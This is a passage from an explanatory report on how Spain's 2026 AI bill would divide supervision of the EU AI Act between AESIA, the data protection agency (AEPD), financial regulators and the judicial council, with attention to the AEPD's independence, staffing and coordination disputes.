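The draft's annex initially listed every purpose and offence that the Act lets member states include, so the government could later remove those it considered unacceptable in Spain.

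By the time the AEPD examined the intermediate draft, the government had removed this procedure but kept the penalties for breaking it. The AEPD found this confusing and recommended deleting the penalties until Spain had regulated the procedure. The government kept them in the published bill but lowered them from very serious to serious.

Without national rules, Spanish police cannot lawfully use live face identification in public places, even to find an abducted child, and a judge cannot authorise individual uses. Under the bill, any live use would therefore count as the very serious infringement in Article 14, and the milder penalties would have almost no effect. The police would be exempt from fines, but a private contractor operating the system for them could face the highest fine.

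Keeping these penalties would also make the law harder to pass, because they are one of three provisions with organic rank, which requires an absolute majority in Congress. The other two are the electoral designation and the penalty for searching recorded images without authorisation. If a new government left out all three, it could present the rest as an ordinary law, although the doubt about the judicial council's functions would remain.

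### Banks, insurers and products

The Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, the CNMV (Comisión Nacional del Mercado de Valores), would each supervise credit scoring by the firms they already oversee. The directorate-general for insurance and pension funds would supervise AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance. AESIA would still supervise a bank's use of AI to select job applicants, because AI used in employment falls under AESIA.

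Credit scoring by other firms, such as a phone company that scores customers before selling them a handset in instalments, has no named supervisor. Neither financial authority oversees it, and the bill excludes all credit scoring from AESIA's list of essential services. AESIA therefore supervises it under the residual clauses. This does not conflict with Article 74(8), which does not cover credit.

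Existing regulators keep their role for AI in regulated products. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) gives machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices as examples. For vehicles, however, the bill lets sectoral rules determine the authorities. A regulator that lacks the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI can tell AESIA, which then takes over until the regulator reports that it is ready.

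The bill contains one exception that the draft did not, under which AESIA would supervise high-risk AI in radio equipment, the EU category for devices with a wireless connection. A connected toy could then have two supervisors, the toy regulator and AESIA.

### The default clause and the ban on nudification apps

Article 5(9) would cover the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, because it expressly includes prohibited practices added by an amendment to the Act. If the bill were in force, AESIA would supervise the ban until the cabinet chose another authority, which could well be the AEPD.

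The draft's residual clause instead had the secretary of state choose the authority alone, after checking that it had enough money and staff. No authority was competent until that choice was made. The bill avoids this gap but drops the check on resources.

However, AESIA could not fine anyone for breaching the ban itself, because Article 14 of the bill punishes only practices (a) to (h). The government had approved the text before the EU formally adopted the new prohibition. AESIA could use the Act's own powers to order a nudification app off the market, and could fine a company that ignored its provisional measures up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Publishing an unlabelled deepfake carries the same maximum fine, but labelling it would avoid that fine. A new bill would have to add the practice to Article 14 before a breach of the ban could carry the €35 million maximum.

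## Can the data protection agency do its part independently and with enough staff?

The AEPD has strong guarantees of independence, and the 2026 bill resolved most of its objections to taking direction from AESIA or the digital ministry. Staffing is the bigger problem. The AEPD estimated that it would need 45 new posts under an earlier division of the work, and the bill set aside no money for them. Now that the bill has lapsed, the agency must deal with AI mainly through data protection law.

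### Lorenzo Cotino, the AEPD's president

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, became president of the AEPD in early 2025. The president has protections that AESIA's director lacks. The cabinet appoints the president for five years, after a vote in the justice committee of Congress, and can dismiss the president only on grounds listed in the data protection statute. The AEPD's own rules also forbid its staff and governing bodies to seek or accept instructions.

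Jove Villares (2025), in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial*, cites work Cotino published in 2024, before he took office, for the points that the AI Act regulates AI as a product, within the EU's product-safety framework, and that AESIA can play a fundamental role in leading, planning and organising supervision. Under Cotino, the AEPD has since tried to limit what that leadership may involve. This is compatible with his earlier view, because AESIA could lead by publishing guidance and organising joint work without giving the AEPD orders.

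In Madrid in May 2026, Cotino argued that AI will require more human control but that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). He also called for a clearer European framework. In June, three days after parliament published the bill, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's top data protection authority and quoted the warning "La sociedad debe estar vigilante" (society must be vigilant). The AEPD's legal report on the intermediate draft contains its detailed objections.

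### What the AEPD can do without the bill

Data protection law applies to any AI system that processes personal data, so the AEPD already has power over much of the AI in use in Spain. It can investigate, order changes, ban a particular use of data and fine companies.

In October 2026, the AEPD (2026) announced that it had warned two town councils about video surveillance projects that included AI. One project involved face detection or recognition. The other would detect people and vehicles, generate metadata and let an operator search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph.

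Neither council had started using its system, so the AEPD did not declare an infringement but warned them that the plans might not comply with data protection law. The agency said that each use of a technology needs a specific purpose and must pass an analysis of necessity and proportionality, and that availability alone does not justify using it. It wants councils to consider data protection from the first stages of a project, including when they choose, buy and configure a system. It also said that the law does not prevent public bodies from using such technology if the safeguards match the risks.

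The AEPD can also act against national police forces. *The AEPD fines the Guardia Civil for deploying electric stun guns* (apd.cat, April 2026) reported that the agency had sanctioned the Civil Guard over stun guns with built-in cameras. The force had not carried out an impact assessment, and its records did not show how long it actually kept the data. The same duties apply when a police force buys AI software that processes personal data, although this case did not involve AI.

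Some of the AEPD's work on AI is advice. In January 2026 it published a note on using other people's images in AI systems, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Information note analysing risks arising from using third-party images* (2026). In October it recommended that users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their behalf, set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent authorisations, and review the agents' memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

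### The same cameras under the AI Act

A market surveillance authority could examine the same cameras, but it would ask different questions and could give different orders.

| | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The council, which decides why and how to use the data | The company that provides the system, and the council as its user |
| What the authority examines | Whether this use of personal data is lawful, necessary and secure | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and whether the council uses it properly |
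| What an order can do | Stop or change the council's use of the data | Also take the system off the market for every buyer |
| Systems without personal data | Not covered | Covered |

If the AEPD stops one council from using a system, the provider can still offer it to other councils. The AI Act would let an authority deal with the provider directly. Under the bill, the authority could also have a laboratory test the system and charge the provider if the test revealed a breach.

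A system that meets the AI Act's requirements can still break data protection law. Jove Villares gives the example of a system that passes AESIA's checks but that the AEPD then stops because of how it processes personal data. He points out that market surveillance mainly concerns product quality and protects rights as a consequence, whereas the AEPD exists to protect a fundamental right.

The AEPD would therefore have three roles under the AI Act and a Spanish law. It would fully supervise the systems assigned to it and continue to apply data protection law to all other AI that uses personal data. As a body that protects fundamental rights, it could also use Article 77 of the Act to request the documentation of high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, even when another authority supervises them.

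The bill places municipal police cameras with facial recognition under the judicial council's supervision, but the AEPD could still send a town council a warning like the one it issued in October.

### Zero euros or 45 posts

The government justified its zero-cost estimate by arguing that AESIA already had staff and that other authorities could sign agreements with it for "the most technical aspects" of supervision.

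This argument has some merit, because Spain hardly needs a separate team of machine-learning engineers in every authority. But as the AEPD replied, technical analysis is only part of the job. An authority also has to handle complaints, advise companies, record serious incidents, conduct inspections, withdraw products and alert the public. The agency said it could not carry out these tasks with its current resources, and that the lack of funding breached Article 70(3) of the AI Act.

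The AEPD made two estimates:

- For the first draft, it estimated €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and seven support posts.
- For the extra duties in the intermediate draft, it added seven senior posts at a cost of €450,000.

Together these total 45 posts and €3.45 million. For comparison, the ministry expected AESIA, which covers a much wider range of systems, to have 55 employees in early 2026.

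Neither estimate fits the 2026 bill. The first draft gave the AEPD police and border systems, and the intermediate draft still included policing. The extra duties were probably general biometrics and the scraping of facial images, which the bill also gives the AEPD. But the bill moved policing to the judicial council, so the AEPD would presumably need fewer people than it had calculated. It would still have to act as the notified body for biometric systems that immigration and asylum authorities use, and supervise biometric systems in private companies, which could be a large job.

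The bill contains no budget or posts for the AEPD. Its only commitment to provide sufficient resources for supervision is to AESIA, as part of that agency's planned reform. The clause that lets AESIA stand in for product regulators that lack resources does not cover the AEPD. The AEPD also could not simply hire contractors as inspectors, because the bill requires inspectors to be career civil servants or staff with the legal status of a public authority.

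The AEPD also asked for at least six months between the law's publication and its entry into force, so that authorities could prepare. The government kept the original date, the day after publication.

Meanwhile, the agency's ordinary workload is growing. In 2025 it received a record 30,931 complaints, 64% more than the year before, and imposed sanctions totalling €48.1 million, according to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims forces the AEPD to supervise* (2026). The AEPD's annual report, *Memoria 2025*, says that AI and the growing number of EU regulations are considerably expanding the work of data protection authorities. The consultancy BDO says complaints are putting the agency under increasing pressure as it prepares for new duties, including those under the AI Act. Cotino expects supervision to use automation, which may help to sort complaints but cannot replace the inspectors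 the bill requires.

### Does coordination threaten independence?

The government had good reasons to want a central coordinator. It spread supervision over several authorities to use their expertise, and without coordination they could give a company contradictory answers about the same system. The preamble published by the Congreso de los Diputados stresses legal certainty and the need to avoid duplication. AESIA is a natural choice because, as Jove Villares notes, it exists to supervise AI, while for the other authorities this is an additional task.

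The AEPD objects to central control but accepts some central services. It recommended that the draft clarify whether there was a single window for complaints, and it wanted AESIA to tell other authorities about a company's earlier fines.

The AEPD can remain independent even if another body coordinates its work through binding decisions. The European Data Protection Board can already adopt decisions that bind the AEPD in cross-border disputes, but the board consists of independent authorities. AESIA's director follows ministry guidelines, so binding instructions from AESIA could give the government an indirect way to influence the AEPD. This objection would be much weaker if AESIA became fully independent.

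The AEPD raised five main objections to the intermediate draft.

The draft bill allowed AESIA to give other authorities technical assistance, under agreements with them, by processing their cases and possibly exercising their public powers. The AEPD wanted an explicit exemption for independent authorities because it did not want to depend on AESIA to do its job. The bill still has no such exemption, but it limits help with cases to auxiliary tasks and allows support with public powers only if this does not affect the other authority's independence or specialisation. The AEPD could refuse to sign an agreement, but it might have to accept one if it lacks the staff to do the work itself.

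The draft would have let AESIA, in exceptional cases, adopt any measures necessary to deal with a serious incident, even if another authority supervised the system. The AEPD pointed out that the draft also let the competent authority adopt provisional measures, so the two authorities could clash. The bill lets AESIA only propose, promote or coordinate measures, within each authority's competences. This resolves most of the AEPD's objection.

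The draft bill required authorities to report to AESIA on their money and staff every year, or whenever it asked. The AEPD asked why, since the AI Act requires a report to the Commission only every two years. The bill now requires reports to the Commission on the Act's timetable, and AESIA only coordinates and forwards them.

The draft already said that a joint commission's decisions would not bind independent authorities. The AEPD wanted the same guarantee for coordination measures that AESIA adopted on its own. The bill instead limits AESIA's coordination role to encouraging collaboration. However, Article 8(9) mentions further coordination measures that the government may establish by regulation, without repeating the guarantee. A later regulation could therefore reopen the dispute, although it could not override the independence that EU law gives the AEPD.

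Both the draft law and the bill make the digital ministry's directorate-general for AI the notifying authority for Annex III systems. Under the draft, the directorate could therefore have penalised the AEPD when the agency acted as a notified body. The AEPD argued that the Act did not provide for such penalties. That argument is weak because Article 99(4) expressly lists breaches by notified bodies, but the concern about the agency's independence is sound. The bill exempts market surveillance authorities from the directorate's supervision and penalties when they act as notified bodies. The disadvantage is that the directorate could not check whether the AEPD had the technical skills to assess these systems.

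The government also dropped two arrangements the AEPD had criticised. Authorities would no longer need a prior report from AESIA to set up their own sandbox, and AESIA would no longer run the only channel for anonymous reports.

### The joint commission

The bill creates a joint commission (Comisión mixta de colaboración) in which all market surveillance authorities, including regional ones, exchange information and good practice. AESIA chairs it, provides the secretariat and manages its work. The members write their own rules of procedure. When a matter concerns public security, terrorism, organised crime or critical infrastructure, the interior ministry's secretariat of state for security also takes part.

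The commission's decisions do not bind the judicial council or any independent administrative authority, such as the AEPD. For other bodies, the bill provides only that the commission will promote uniform criteria based on consensus, so its decisions probably would not bind them either. Jove Villares criticised the 2025 draft for giving the commission a crucial task without specifying its functions and means. The published bill describes the commission's purpose a little better but still gives it few tools.

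In individual cases, the authorities would rely on their duty to request reports from each other, which has a deadline of ten working days. For example, AESIA might investigate a recruitment tool and find that it also infers candidates' ethnicity from video. That could be prohibited practice (g), which falls under the AEPD, so AESIA would have to consult the AEPD first. The bill does not require AESIA to follow the AEPD's report.

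### Where the two agencies' work overlaps

Even a perfect division of AI systems would leave overlaps, because the AEPD applies data protection law to systems that AESIA supervises. Jove Villares identifies several duties that the two agencies would need to interpret consistently:

| Subject | AI Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data quality and control of bias | Lawful, accurate and minimal use of personal data |
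| Information | Transparency about the system | Telling people how their data will be used |
| Human oversight | Systems that people can supervise effectively | Right to human intervention in automated decisions |
| Impact assessment | Effects on fundamental rights | Risks of the data processing |

He sees little overlap on accuracy and robustness, where AESIA has the main role and the AEPD would act only if data security were affected. For the other subjects he recommends common criteria, joint protocols and guides that let an organisation do both impact assessments together. The agencies could agree on much of this without a new law.

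Jove Villares also suggests a single channel for complaints to both agencies. Under the bill, AESIA's single window covers only complaints under the AI Act, so someone who believes a recruitment tool treated them unfairly and misused their data might still have to complain twice.

### The regional data protection authorities

Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia have their own data protection authorities. They supervise regional and local public bodies, and other entities that exercise public functions within the region's powers, but not ordinary private companies. For example, a warning to Barcelona's city council about AI cameras would come from the Catalan authority instead of the AEPD. Madrid had a similar authority from 2001 to 2013. Jove Villares argues that Madrid's present transparency and data protection council does not count as one because it is part of a regional government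 department.

He expected the regional authorities to have only a small role under the 2025 draft, mostly in policing and criminal justice. One possible case was RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. In his view, it follows fixed rules and is not an AI system under the Act, but Catalonia might add AI to it. The 2026 bill assigns supervision of such systems to the judicial council, which removes most of the work he had foreseen. The regional authorities would mainly be left to supervise biometric systems in regional and local bodies outside policing and the courts.

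Regions can also create bodies that monitor AI but cannot impose penalties. Galicia did so in April 2025 with a law that gives existing data protection officers the added role of AI commissioner. Commissioners watch over the use of AI and warn of risks. Jove Villares likes combining data protection and AI oversight, but warns that the officers may not have time for both and says the law should have guaranteed them more staff and technical resources.
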